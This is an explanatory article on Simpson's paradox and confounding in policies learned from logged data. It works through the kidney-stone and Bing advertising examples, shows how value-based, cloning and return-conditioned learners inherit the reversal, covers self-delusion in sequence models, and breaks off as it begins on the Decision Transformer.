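# Simpson's paradox in policies learned from historical records, and how a learning agent can avoid it

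## How pooled records can reverse a comparison

Simpson's paradox occurs when one of two options has better results in the pooled records but the other has better results in every subgroup. A system trained on records of past decisions will then pick the worse option if it chooses whatever did best overall. The usual medical example compares two ways of removing kidney stones: open surgery and percutaneous nephrolithotomy ("puncture" for short), a keyhole operation in which the surgeon takes the stone out through a small incision. Each cell in the table gives the number of patients cured out of the number treated.

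| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81/87 (93%) | 192/263 (73%) | 273/350 (78%) |
| Puncture | 234/270 (87%) | 55/80 (69%) | 289/350 (83%) |
| Both treatments | 315/357 (88%) | 247/343 (72%) | 562/700 (80%) |

Surgery did better than puncture by about six percentage points on small stones and about four on large stones. But puncture did better by almost five points in the last column, so anyone who saw only that column would recommend puncture.

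The arithmetic is correct, but the two groups of patients were different. Three quarters of the surgery patients (263 of 350) had large stones, which are harder to cure by either method, compared with fewer than a quarter of the puncture patients (80 of 350). Surgery's 78% success rate therefore comes mostly from hard cases, while puncture's 83% comes mostly from easier ones. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) attribute this difference to the doctors, who knew the size of each stone and preferred puncture, the less invasive treatment, for less serious cases.

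The counts go back to Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, a study in the *British Medical Journal* that set out to find the most successful and cost-effective way of treating kidney stones. It covered 1,052 patients, whom a group of London hospitals treated between 1972 and 1985, according to *Confounding*, a post on Léon Bottou's website. A treatment counted as successful if the stone was gone, or smaller than 2 mm, after three months, and that is all "cured" means in the table. Surgery against puncture wasn't even the study's main result. Another 328 patients received shockwave lithotripsy, which breaks up the stone from outside the body. It succeeded in 92% of cases and cost about £1,789 per patient, against £1,861 for puncture and £3,500 for surgery. Charig and colleagues came down in favour of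 shockwaves. (The remaining 24 patients had both puncture and shockwaves.)

Julious and Mullee later used the surgery and puncture figures in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox* (1994) as an example of an effect that statisticians had known for almost a century. Karl Pearson described a related effect in 1899. According to the wiki page *Simpson paradox*, he found that skull length and breadth were almost uncorrelated among men (0.087) and among women (−0.042), but had a correlation of 0.197 when the sexes were pooled. Udny Yule made a similar point in 1903. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* also cites a full reversal in an exercise that Nagel and Cohen set for logic students in 1934. Edward Simpson published his paper on interpreting such tables in 1951, and Colin Blyth named the paradox after him in 1972.

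### What the records measure and what a policy needs

A *stratum* is a subgroup of cases that share the same value of some variable, such as the patients with large stones. Stone size is a *confounder*, a variable that influences both the action someone takes and the outcome. A confounder is *recorded* if its value is in the data and *unrecorded* otherwise. Stone size is recorded here, but a hospital database might hold only treatments and results, and nobody could reconstruct the first two columns from it.

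The 700 patient histories are *logged data*, meaning records of past situations, the actions people or machines took in them, and the outcomes. The rule used to choose those actions is the *behaviour policy*. In the hospitals, it was the judgement of clinicians, who sent 77% of large-stone patients to surgery but only 24% of small-stone patients. The rule that an agent derives from logged data is the *learned policy*.

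P(y | a) is how often outcome y occurred among the cases that received action a, so P(cure | surgery) is 78%. P(y | do(a)) is how often y would occur if everyone received a. Someone choosing between treatments needs P(y | do(a)), because a new policy will give surgery to patients whom the old doctors would have sent for a puncture. *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (Lu, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) uses the kidney stone example to explain this notation and describes confounding as the discrepancy between the two probabilities.

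They also draw the causal graph, which has three nodes (stone size, treatment and cure) and three arrows. Stone size points to treatment because doctors looked at the stone before choosing a treatment. Stone size also points to cure because large stones are harder to cure. Treatment points to cure, and this arrow represents the effect that anyone comparing the treatments wants to know. Treatment and cure are therefore associated through two routes, the direct arrow and a path from treatment back to stone size and then forward to cure. If a hospital imposed one treatment on everybody, stone size would no longer affect the choice, so the arrow from size to treatment would disappear and only the direct route would remain.

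When the confounder is recorded, *adjustment* recovers the do() quantity from the logged data:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z)

Here z ranges over the strata. The formula averages the outcome rates within strata, weighting each stratum by its share of the whole population. The pooled rate P(y | a) averages the same rates but weights each stratum by P(z | a), its share of the patients who received a. The behaviour policy affects the comparison only through these weights.

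Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones. So:

P(cure | do(surgery)) = 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 ≈ 0.833

P(cure | do(puncture)) = 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 ≈ 0.779

After adjustment, surgery leads by 5.4 points, whereas it trailed by 4.6 points in the pooled rates. *Causal Confirmation Measures* applies the same population weights to the same table and also finds surgery ahead. The table is weak evidence about which treatment is better, though. Some cells have so few patients that the standard error of the adjusted difference is about 3.4 points, so the true difference could plausibly be zero, and the pooled difference is no more certain. The table still shows how the reversal works, and for that purpose one can treat its rates as exact.

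We can trust the adjusted figures over the pooled ones if we assume, as Bottou's post does, that the way success depends on the patient's condition and the procedure stays the same when the mix of patients changes or doctors choose procedures differently. If surgery clears 73% of large stones under the old habits, it should clear about 73% of them under a new policy too. The pooled 78% would change as soon as doctors sent different patients to surgery. This assumption is about how the world works, so it has to come from outside the table. For some other causal graphs, the pooled figure is the right one. *The Simpson's paradox unraveled* (Hernán, Clayton and Keiding, 2011) found that the paradox in Simpson's own example disappears once subject-matter knowledge guides the analysis.

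### How much confounding it takes to flip the sign

It helps to split the pooled gap into a part that comes from the treatments and a part that comes from the patients. Take the 350 surgery patients and ask how many would have recovered at puncture's cure rates. The answer is 87 × 0.867 + 263 × 0.688, or about 256, which is 73.2%. In fact 78.0% of them recovered, so surgery was worth about +4.8 points to the patients who got it. Now compare that 73.2% with the 82.6% that puncture achieved on its own patients. Both figures use puncture's cure rates and differ only in the mix of stones, and the difference is about −9.4 points. The two parts add up to the pooled gap:

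−4.6 ≈ +4.8 − 9.4

For any two actions a and b the same split reads:

P(y | a) − P(y | b) = Σ_z [P(y | a, z) − P(y | b, z)] P(z | a) + Σ_z P(y | b, z) [P(z | a) − P(z | b)]

The first sum is the effect among the cases that received a. The second is the case-mix term. (The effect here is 4.8 points and not the 5.4 from adjustment because most surgery patients had large stones, where surgery's advantage is smaller. Starting from the puncture patients instead would give an effect of +5.9 and a case-mix term of −10.5, with the same total.)

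The pooled comparison has the wrong sign exactly when the case-mix term has the opposite sign to the effect and is larger in size. If the effect also has the same sign in every stratum, as in the kidney stone example, the reversal is a full case of Simpson's paradox.

With only two strata, the case-mix term is the product of two differences. The first is in allocation, since 24.9% of surgery patients had small stones against 77.1% of puncture patients, a difference of −52.3 points. The second is in the success rate of puncture, which was 86.7% for small stones and 68.8% for large ones, a difference of 17.9 points. Multiplying −0.523 by 0.179 gives −0.094. If either difference were zero, the term would be zero. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, likewise attribute the paradox to an overlooked confounder together with its disproportionate allocation.

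*Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* applies Cornfield's inequality, a shortcut for spotting a reversal, to the kidney-stone table. Cure rates differ by 16 points between small and large stones but by only 5 points between treatments, which the paper takes as indicating a reversal. This test can't be enough by itself, because the difference between stone sizes would not distort the comparison of treatments if both had received the same mix of stones. The paper's correlation coefficients are a better test because they include how treatments were allocated by stone size. The correlation is 0.06 between treatment and cure, 0.20 between stone size and cure, and 0.52 between stone size and treatment. The product of the last two is about 0.10, which is more than 0.06, so the sign of the treatment's coefficient changes when stone size is added to a regression.

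Most confounding does not reverse a comparison, but it still biases the estimate. Suppose that 40% of the puncture patients had had small stones instead of 77%, with every cure rate in the first two columns unchanged. Puncture's pooled rate would have been 75.9%. Surgery would correctly have led by 2.1 points in the pooled records, but its benefit to the patients who received it would still have been 4.8 points. The comparison reverses once the share of small stones among puncture patients passes about 52%. An agent that only had to name the better treatment would still choose correctly at 40%. An agent that had to decide whether surgery's benefit justified about £1,600 more per patient, plus the risks of a major operation, might choose wrongly. The case-mix term can also have the same sign as the effect and make a good option look better than it is. Julious and Mullee accordingly define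 Simpson's paradox as an extreme example of confounding, and Charig's 1995 reply, also headed *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, quotes their definition.

### A reversal in machine-made logs

Bottou and colleagues found the same pattern in the logs of the Bing search engine, where software, not a doctor, decides which advertisements to show. They wanted to know whether a strong advertisement at the top of a results page helps or hurts the one below it. From three hours of traffic, they drew 2,000 pages where the system estimated the top advertisement's click probability at below 15% and 2,000 where it estimated 15% or more. Users clicked the second advertisement on 6.2% of the pages with a weak top advertisement and 7.5% of those with a strong one, so a strong top advertisement appeared to help the one below it.

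Then they split the pages again, by the system's click estimate for the second advertisement. Among pages where that estimate was low, the click rate was 5.1% under a weak top advertisement and 4.8% under a strong one. Among pages where it was high, the rates were 18.1% and 15.6%. In both groups the rate was higher under a weak top advertisement, the reverse of the pooled result. A quarter of the pages with a strong top advertisement also had a high estimate for the second, compared with 9% of the others. When the pooled gap is broken down as before, this difference in mix contributes about +2.1 points and the comparison within strata contributes about −0.9.

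Bottou and colleagues are rightly much less confident about this example than about the kidney stones. They explain the reversal by saying that some searches are more commercial than others, and people who mean to buy something click more on everything. But the logs don't record the user's intention. The click estimate for the second advertisement depends on the search query, so it carries some information about intention, and Bottou and colleagues have to assume that it carries enough. They warn that unknown confounders might reverse the conclusion again.

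*Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (Dai and Wang, 2025) proves that, for any number of additional variables, one can construct a probability distribution in which the comparison reverses each time another variable is included. Its worked example starts with success rates of 80% and 60% and reverses three times as three variables are added one by one. The proof shows that such distributions exist, but not how often real data behave this way, so it is no reason to give up on splitting data. For the kidney stones, Bottou's post suggests that a second reversal could come from whether an experienced surgeon was available. That could easily have affected both the choice of treatment and its success, and the table doesn't record it. The adjusted rates of 83.3% and 77.9% are correct for do(surgery) and do(puncture) only if no such variable mattered once stone size was known, which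 the counts alone can't show.

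## Working out whether a learner will inherit the reversal

Suppose the hospitals' database had never included stone size. Such gaps are common. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) points out that recording everything that influenced a decision can be too expensive or impossible. Without stone size, a learner would have 700 rows, each with a treatment and a result, which could be summarized as four counts, the cures and failures after each treatment.

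To find out whether a learner inherits the reversal, work out which policy it derives from those four counts, then score that policy with the adjusted rates from the full table (83.3% for surgery, 77.9% for puncture). The scoring is easy, because policies that can't see the stone differ only in q, the share of patients they send to surgery:

cure rate = 83.3% × q + 77.9% × (1 − q)

Puncture for everyone (q = 0) is the worst such policy, and surgery for everyone is the best. The doctors, who could see the stones, cured 562 of 700 patients, or 80.3%.

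### Four learners and 700 records

A value-based learner, such as Q-learning or one of its many descendants, estimates the reward that follows each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. With a single decision and no recorded state, the value of a treatment is its pooled cure rate, so the learner compares 78.0% with 82.6% and gives everyone puncture. It predicts a cure rate of 82.6% but achieves 77.9%, which is 2.4 percentage points worse than the doctors it learned from. Weighting each record by the inverse of its propensity (the probability that the behaviour policy chose that treatment for that patient) would not help, because without stone size the estimated propensity of each treatment is 50% for every patient.

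Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to predict what the expert did in a given situation. It never uses the outcome column, so a reversal in the outcomes can't affect what it learns. Here the doctors chose each treatment 350 times, so the clone sends half its patients to surgery at random and cures 80.6% overall. If we take the table's rates as exact, that is slightly better than the doctors did, because they gave surgery mostly to patients with large stones, who gain 4.3 points from it, and puncture mostly to patients with small stones, who would have gained 6.4 points from surgery. A clone that always took the most common action would face an exact tie, so one extra record would decide the treatment of every future patient.

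Return-conditioned learners turn the prediction around. They learn which actions went with which outcomes, and at decision time the user asks for an action that goes with a good outcome. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | cured) = P(a) P(cured | a) / P(cured)

Of the 562 cured patients, 289 had puncture, so P(puncture | cured) is 51.4%. A learner that samples from this distribution cures 80.5% of patients, close to the clone's rate. A learner that always takes the most likely action gives everyone puncture, which is the full reversal. Because of the factor P(a), the result also depends on how often the doctors chose each treatment. If they had used surgery for more than 51.4% of patients, with the same pooled cure rates, the most likely action would have been surgery. That would have been the right answer, but only because the doctors used surgery more often.

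The remaining kind of learner builds a model of the environment from the logs and plans with it. Planning requires predicting what would happen if the agent took an action, but the model can only learn what happened when the behaviour policy took it. *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (Wang, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows that a model's predictions of the next state go wrong in the same way as the pooled cure rates, because they give too much weight to cases in which the behaviour policy favoured the action. The behaviour policy favoured puncture for small stones, so the model predicts an 82.6% cure rate for puncture and the planner chooses it, as the value-based learner does. *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (Zhu, Yu and Zhang, 2022) shows more generally that if a loss depends only on the logged state, action, reward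 and next state, minimising it fits the learner to the way rewards followed actions under the behaviour policy. This applies to deep Q-learning, soft actor-critic and conservative Q-learning.

The table below compares each learner's policy with and without stone size in its data.

| Learner | Policy without stone size | Cure rate | Policy with stone size | Cure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based, or planning with a learned model | Puncture for all | 77.9% | Surgery for all | 83.3% |
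| Behaviour cloning, sampling | Surgery for 50% | 80.6% | The doctors' own | 80.3% |
| Return-conditioned, sampling | Surgery for 48.6% | 80.5% | Surgery for 26% of small and 78% of large stones | 80.4% |
| Return-conditioned, most likely action | Puncture for all | 77.9% | Puncture for small stones, surgery for large | 80.0% |

Adding stone size fixes the value-based learner and the planner completely. It helps the return-conditioned learner much less, and that learner still chooses puncture for small stones. Among cured patients with small stones, 234 of 315 had puncture, mainly because the doctors had given puncture to 270 of the 357 patients in that group. So this learner has a second weakness that recording the confounder doesn't remove. Its choices reflect how often the doctors used each treatment as well as how well the treatment worked.

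### Why pessimism does not help

In offline reinforcement learning, a few lucky outcomes can make an action look excellent when the logs rarely contain it. Conservative Q-learning addresses this by adding a penalty to the loss. The penalty lowers an action's estimated value if the learner would choose the action more often than it appears in the logs, and raises it if the learner would choose the action less often.

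Puncture makes up half the records, though, so it isn't rare. If the two treatments had equal values, the learner would choose each half the time, as in the logs, and the penalty would have no effect. The penalty can therefore narrow the gap between the two values but can't reverse it. With a reward of 1 for a cure and a penalty weight of 1, the gap shrinks from 4.6 points to about 2.3, and puncture still has the higher value.

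Subtracting a margin for statistical uncertainty also fails. Two standard errors are 4.4 points for surgery and 4.1 for puncture, so the cautious estimates are 73.6% and 78.5%, and puncture's lead grows slightly. More records would shrink both margins towards zero but leave the bias unchanged. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) treats unrecorded confounding as a separate issue from the coverage problem that conservative Q-learning addresses. Subtracting the margin could have changed the choice if the doctors had seldom used puncture, but it would have done so whether puncture was the worse or the better treatment.

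### Two hospitals with the same records

Neither a more sophisticated learning algorithm nor a much larger database can solve this problem. An example with two imaginary hospitals shows why.

In Hospital A, everything is as in the full table. Doctors look at the stone, send most large ones to surgery, and surgery is better for both sizes. In Hospital B, stone size makes no difference to anything. Doctors choose by tossing a coin, surgery cures 78.0% of the patients who get it, and puncture cures 82.6%. Neither hospital records stone size. Both produce rows in the following proportions:

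| | Cured | Not cured |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 39.0% | 11.0% |
| Puncture | 41.3% | 8.7% |

Surgery is 5.4 points better in Hospital A, and puncture is 4.6 points better in Hospital B.

A learner is a procedure that turns records into a policy, so if the records have the same distribution in both hospitals, its policies do too. A learner that picks puncture loses 5.4 points in Hospital A, one that picks surgery loses 4.6 in Hospital B, and one that splits the patients loses something in each. A million more rows would estimate the four percentages more precisely, and a bigger network could fit them more closely, but the percentages would still be the same for both hospitals.

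Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for any sequential decision environment of the kind they consider, another produces the same logged rewards and transitions but responds differently when an agent acts. They conclude that the standard assumptions don't determine the best policy, "however many samples are provided". Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, draw the practical conclusion that scaling up training on confounded data does not improve performance. Their main experiment gave every learner the same million training steps, so the 2026 proof supports this claim more than their scores do.

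Telling the hospitals apart requires information beyond the four counts. Knowing how the doctors chose treatments would be enough, if that included the missing column for each patient. Assigning treatments at random to some new patients would also work. The cure rates for the two treatments would settle near 83.3% and 77.9% in Hospital A, and near 78.0% and 82.6% in Hospital B.

### When the reversal is not inherited

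Pooled records aren't enough to rule out a reversal, but plenty of logged data is still safe to learn from. Whether a particular log is safe depends mostly on how people or software chose the actions in it.

In the best case, the agent's *state*, the information it bases each decision on, already contains the confounder. A value-based learner with access to stone size chooses surgery for both sizes. The state must also include anything else that influenced both the choice and the result, such as whether an experienced surgeon was available. Sometimes the agent can recover a missing variable from its recent history, as when a robot without a speed sensor works out its speed from successive positions.

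The reversal also can't arise if the actions had nothing to do with the missing variable. In Hospital B the doctors tossed a coin, so the pooled cure rates were the true effects. Bareinboim and colleagues call the general assumption "no unmeasured confounder", and under it P(y | do(a)) equals P(y | a). If software chose the actions and the log contains every input it used, the learner can still compare cases with identical inputs, because they received different actions only by chance. If the software had no randomness, those cases all received the same action and there is nothing to compare. The assumption is harder to trust when a person chose the actions, because nobody logs everything a doctor notices.

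Finally, the variable's influence may be too weak to change the ranking. If the doctors had sent fewer than about 64% of small stones to puncture and fewer than about 64% of large stones to surgery, instead of the actual 76% and 77%, a value-based learner would have chosen surgery, though it would still have underestimated the benefit. A confounder that nobody recorded can still be strong, because an expert can react to something strongly and consistently without writing it down.

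### Decisions in sequence

So far there has been one decision per patient. In most reinforcement learning problems an action also affects the next state, and the agent then has to decide again. A value-based learner handles this by estimating the value of an action as

reward + γ × (highest value available in the next state)

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Confounding can bias the reward estimate and also the learner's prediction of the next state. Whatever error there is in the next state's value then feeds back into the value of the present action, and from there into the state before. Taking the highest value makes it worse, because the maximum tends to land on whichever action the bias flatters most. If the learner overestimates the reward by the same amount at every step, a discount factor of 0.9 turns that into ten times the error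 in the total.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a small example with two states and two actions. The right policy is to match the action to the state, which earns 8.2 in total with γ = 0.9. A planner that uses the logged data calculates a value of 9 for every combination of state and action, so these values give no basis for choosing between actions. The policy that Bareinboim and colleagues derive from them always chooses the action that doesn't match the state. The correct values they report imply that a mismatched action earns 0.18 per step, compared with 0.82 for a matched one. This policy would therefore earn 1.8 in total, although the planner predicts 9.

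Checking whether the logs satisfy the *Markov property*, a common diagnostic, can't reveal the confounding in this example. Reinforcement learning usually assumes this property, which means that the next state and reward depend on the past only through the current state and action. Both the logs and the data collected by acting satisfy it.

In that example, the environment draws a new value of the hidden variable at every step. If the value persists instead, the error can grow with each decision. If patients whom puncture failed to cure came back for a second one, with the same stones and the same cure rate for each stone size, a learner that treated all visits alike would again predict a cure rate of 82.6%. But most small stones would be gone, and 69% of the returning patients would have large ones. The second puncture would cure only 74.3% of them, so the overestimate would rise from 4.7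 percentage points on the first visit to 8.3 on the second. Recording earlier failures in the state would correct some of the error, because a failed treatment is evidence of a large stone.

### Imitating an expert who saw more

Behaviour cloning did fairly well in the kidney stone case partly because the doctors' use of stone size wasn't helping their patients. Its result there is therefore not a good reason to copy the expert whenever the logs are suspect.

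Suppose instead that the small-stone cure rates were swapped, at 93.1% for puncture and 86.7% for surgery. Then the doctors would have been right to match the treatment to the stone, and they would have cured 82.0% of their patients. A clone without access to stone size would still split its patients evenly between the treatments and cure 80.6%. Even the best policy that didn't use stone size, puncture for everyone, would cure only 81.2%. No amount of imitation could close the gap, because the doctors did better by responding to stone size, which the learner doesn't have.

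Bareinboim and colleagues warn that cloning can fall short in this way even when the expert behaves optimally. They say the same of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain the expert's choices and then looks for a policy that maximises it. They also give a criterion, which can be checked on a causal graph, for when cloning is sure to match the expert. For a single decision, the criterion is that, among cases that look the same to the learner, whatever else the expert saw either had no influence on the expert's action or had no influence on the outcome except through that action.

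One of their examples involves drones that film motorway traffic from above. The footage shows how cars move but not the tail lights of the car in front, which drivers react to. Suppose a learner should keep the same distance from the car in front as human drivers do. If the lights affect that distance only because they show that the car in front is slowing down, and the drone measures the slowing directly, a clone that uses this measurement will reproduce the drivers' distances on average. It will miss some of the drivers' reactions to the lights, but those reactions contain no further information about what the car in front will do. If the lights come on before any slowing is visible from the air, they do contain such information, and the clone is no longer guaranteed to match the drivers' average distances.

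An imitator can meet this condition without any record of rewards, but the guarantee is only that it will match the expert. On the real kidney-stone table, a perfect clone of the doctors would cure 80.3% of patients, while a better policy could cure 83.3%.

### The confounded Hopper

Researchers have mostly tested these ideas by hiding part of the state in a simulated task. Zhu and colleagues modified a pendulum-balancing task in 2022. In 2025, Li and colleagues masked parts of the screen in twelve Atari games, including the opponent's side in Pong. The demonstrator hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better than they were to a learner that couldn't see the opponent. Standard deep Q-learning on these demonstrations scored −20.8, while the demonstrator scored +20.8. But a learner that practised on the masked game without demonstrations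 also scored −20.8 after a million steps, and such learners began to improve only after about three million. Slow learning may explain much of the failure.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported a small offline study in which a standard policy learned the demonstrators' average behaviour and did worse as the confounding grew stronger. A policy that also received a noisy proxy for the hidden variable maintained its performance, though it had both more information and a better method.

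Juliani and colleagues use a harder set of tasks, including Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling over. Its state consists of 11 measurements. The logs contain about three million steps from three policies of different skill, all of which had access to every measurement. The learner never sees one of the 11 measurements, either in the logs or when controlling the robot. In the main example, the hidden measurement is the angle of the thigh joint, which is needed to push off properly. Juliani and colleagues checked that hiding a measurement creates a confounder. Every measurement they tested was related to the action, conditional on the remaining measurements, and to the next state, conditional on the action and the remaining measurements.

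Every learner practised for a million steps in the simulator with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control, so this isn't a purely offline test. It measured whether the confounded logs helped. Plain SAC didn't use the logs, and neither did a recurrent version with a memory of earlier observations. Two other learners received bonus rewards computed from the logs, one using values from conservative Q-learning (CQL) and the other using T-REX, which infers a reward function from logged behaviour. The proposed remedy uses the logs to compute an upper limit on how good each state could be, whatever the hidden variable was doing, and gives the learner a bonus for moving towards states with higher limits.

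The scores are the best average returns that each learner reached. Plain SAC with all 11 measurements reaches about 3,500.

| Hidden from the learner | Plain SAC | CQL bonus | T-REX bonus | Recurrent SAC | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thigh joint angle | 1,450 | 1,096 | 1,344 | 2,432 | 2,762 |
| Leg joint angle | 3,283 | 1,478 | 2,780 | 1,601 | 3,582 |
| Forward velocity | 3,321 | 1,038 | 2,862 | 2,878 | 3,183 |
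| Torso angle and all joint angles | 304 | 557 | 310 | 460 | 305 |

With the thigh angle hidden, plain SAC lost more than half its performance because it lacked a measurement it needed. Confounded data can't be the reason, since plain SAC used no logs. Comparing it with the learners that had a bonus shows the effect of the logs, but the result is less clear than the averages suggest, because each average comes from only five runs, which varied a great deal (the standard deviation for plain SAC was 1,123). The CQL bonus lowered the average score by 354 points, less than the standard error of that difference. The remedy's gain of about 1,300 points is roughly twice its standard error, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

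The damage from the CQL bonus is much clearer when the hidden measurement is the leg angle or the forward velocity. Plain SAC scored almost as well without these as with them, but adding the CQL bonus cut its score by more than half. Confounding could explain this, especially for forward velocity, which directly determines much of the robot's reward. But the bonus might be a poor one even without confounding. Testing a learner with both the CQL bonus and all 11 measurements would settle this, but the results table includes no such learner.

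Juliani and colleagues also found that their remedy's advantage over plain SAC tended to increase with how strongly the hidden measurement was related to future rewards, up to a point. With the torso angle and all the joint angles hidden, no learner could hop properly, with or without the remedy. Memory sometimes worked better than the remedy. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, recurrent SAC reached 7,957 without the angle of the front tip, while every other learner stayed near 2,000. It presumably inferred the missing angle from earlier observations, which puts the confounder back into the state. On the more complicated Ant and Walker robots, recurrent SAC did far worse than plain SAC.

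## Checking a pre-trained sequence model

A sequence model is a neural network, nowadays usually a transformer, that learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. The items can be words, but they can also be the entries of a log: an action, what happened next, another action, and so on. A model that has learned from an expert's log gives a probability for each action the expert might take next:

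P(next action | earlier actions, earlier observations)

This predictor is easy to turn into an agent. At each step, a program draws an action from the predicted probabilities, carries it out, and adds the action and its result to the history the model uses for its next prediction. Chatbots write text in the same way, with words as the actions.

An accurate predictor can still make a bad agent, and there are two faults to check for. The first is that the model has learned P(y | a) from confounded records, like the value-based learner that chose puncture for everyone. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the second self-delusion. The model treats an action it chose itself as evidence about a hidden variable, because the same action was evidence when the expert chose it.

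### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues explain self-delusion with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability. An expert who knows θ always opens box θ. The log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not θ, so half its rows are "box 1, prize" and the other half are "box 2, prize".

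As a predictor of the expert, a model trained on this log is perfect. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

and therefore

P(prize | a = 1) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a = 1) P(θ | a = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

That is correct, since the expert never misses.

When the model plays the game itself, it still gives each box a probability of 1/2, so it picks one at random. Whichever box it picks, the calculation above then predicts a prize there with probability 1, but the model will find a frog in half its games.

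The mistake is in P(θ | a). The expert's choice revealed θ because the expert knew θ, and a coin toss reveals nothing. The right calculation treats the model's choice as an intervention:

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a = 1) P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

This is the adjustment formula again, with θ in place of stone size. If the model observed θ before choosing, both calculations would give the same answer and there would be no delusion.

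The remedy for longer sequences follows the same rule. Observations enter the history as ordinary evidence, and the model's own past actions enter as interventions. In the formula for updating θ, this removes one factor:

- own action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)
- own action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

To see how much that factor matters, Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew the best arm but was careless, pulling it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model then played three runs of 20 rounds with its past pulls entered as interventions, and three with them entered as evidence. It ended up mostly on the best arm in all three intervention runs, but mostly on a wrong arm in two of the evidence runs. In one of those two, it pulled the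 same wrong arm 19 times and won five times.

The model didn't give up on the arm because, under the faulty rule, even a losing pull doubles the odds that this arm is the best one, rather than any particular other arm. The pull itself multiplies those odds by six (0.6/0.1), and the lack of a payout divides them by three (0.75/0.25).

### Telling the two faults apart

In a footnote, Ortega and colleagues describe self-delusion as unrelated to observational confounding. That seems too strong for a single decision, because the wrong answer in the frog game is P(y | a) computed from a confounded log, and the same adjustment corrects it. But a learner with confounded records can't adjust because it lacks the success rates within strata, whereas a self-deluding model can have all those rates right and still make the wrong choice because it updates on its own actions.

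A variant of the kidney-stone table shows this. Suppose again that the small-stone cure rates were swapped, so that puncture is better for small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and surgery is better for large ones (73.0% against 68.8%). A model has learned these rates, along with the doctors' habits, from complete records. It now has to treat a patient whose stone nobody has measured. With a 51% chance that the stone is small, puncture is the better bet, so the model picks puncture, and it fails. If the same cure rates apply to a second treatment, the model's next prediction depends on how its first choice entered the history:

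| First puncture entered as | Chance that the stone is small | Predicted cure rate, second puncture | Predicted cure rate, surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 43% | 79.1% | 78.8% |
| Intervention | 19% | 73.3% | 75.6% |

The doctors used puncture mostly for small stones, so the model takes a puncture in the history as evidence of a small stone, even though the model chose this one itself. It therefore recommends the treatment that has just failed, which is 2.3 percentage points worse than surgery. More records wouldn't help, because the rates were already right. By contrast, the value-based learner with only four counts never updates on its own actions, and goes wrong because its cure rates are biased.

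A sequence model trained on logs without stone size can have both faults, and the remedy for self-delusion is then hard to apply because treating an action as an intervention requires knowing which variables came before it. Ortega and colleagues point out that if opening a box determined where the prize was, choosing box 1 would put the prize there, and a prediction of 1 would be correct. That game and the original one produce identical logs. As with the two hospitals, telling them apart requires information from outside the data.

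### Training the fault away

A model can learn the right rule if the expert is available during training. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the model takes its own action, and the expert then shows what they would have done at that point. The training loss depends on the probability that the model gave to the expert's action, but the history contains the model's action. The model therefore trains on histories in which its past actions carry no information about θ.

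This doesn't work with a fixed log. If the model picks a different action from the one in the log, the log can't show what would have happened next. It also isn't safe to continue with another record that begins with the model's action, because θ may have been different in that record. Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem would persist even if the log contained every possible sequence, so it isn't due to a shortage of data. They left the offline case as an open problem in 2021 and said solving it would take assumptions about the confounder.

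Retraining the model on its own actions is another option, and it needs no expert. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues tested this in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), using a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game and the last five were random. The experts who produced the log knew the whole code and always got it right on the first attempt. A small transformer trained on their games could learn the ten fixed digits but had to guess the rest. It had also learned from the log that the lock opens once an expert has set the switches.

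Douglas and colleagues measured the error in the model's predictions about the lock using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree. Training the model on its own games, with its failures labelled as failures, made these predictions much more accurate, reducing the divergence from 1.39 to 0.18. But the share of games it solved rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The expert log was still useful, because a model trained only on random play solved 0.05% of games. Retraining a model on its own games requires letting it act, which is fine with a simulated padlock but much less so in surgery.

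### Asking for a good result

The Decision Transformer, a sequence model, is the best-known return-conditioned learner. It learns from sequences of states, actions and returns, where a return is the total reward still to come.

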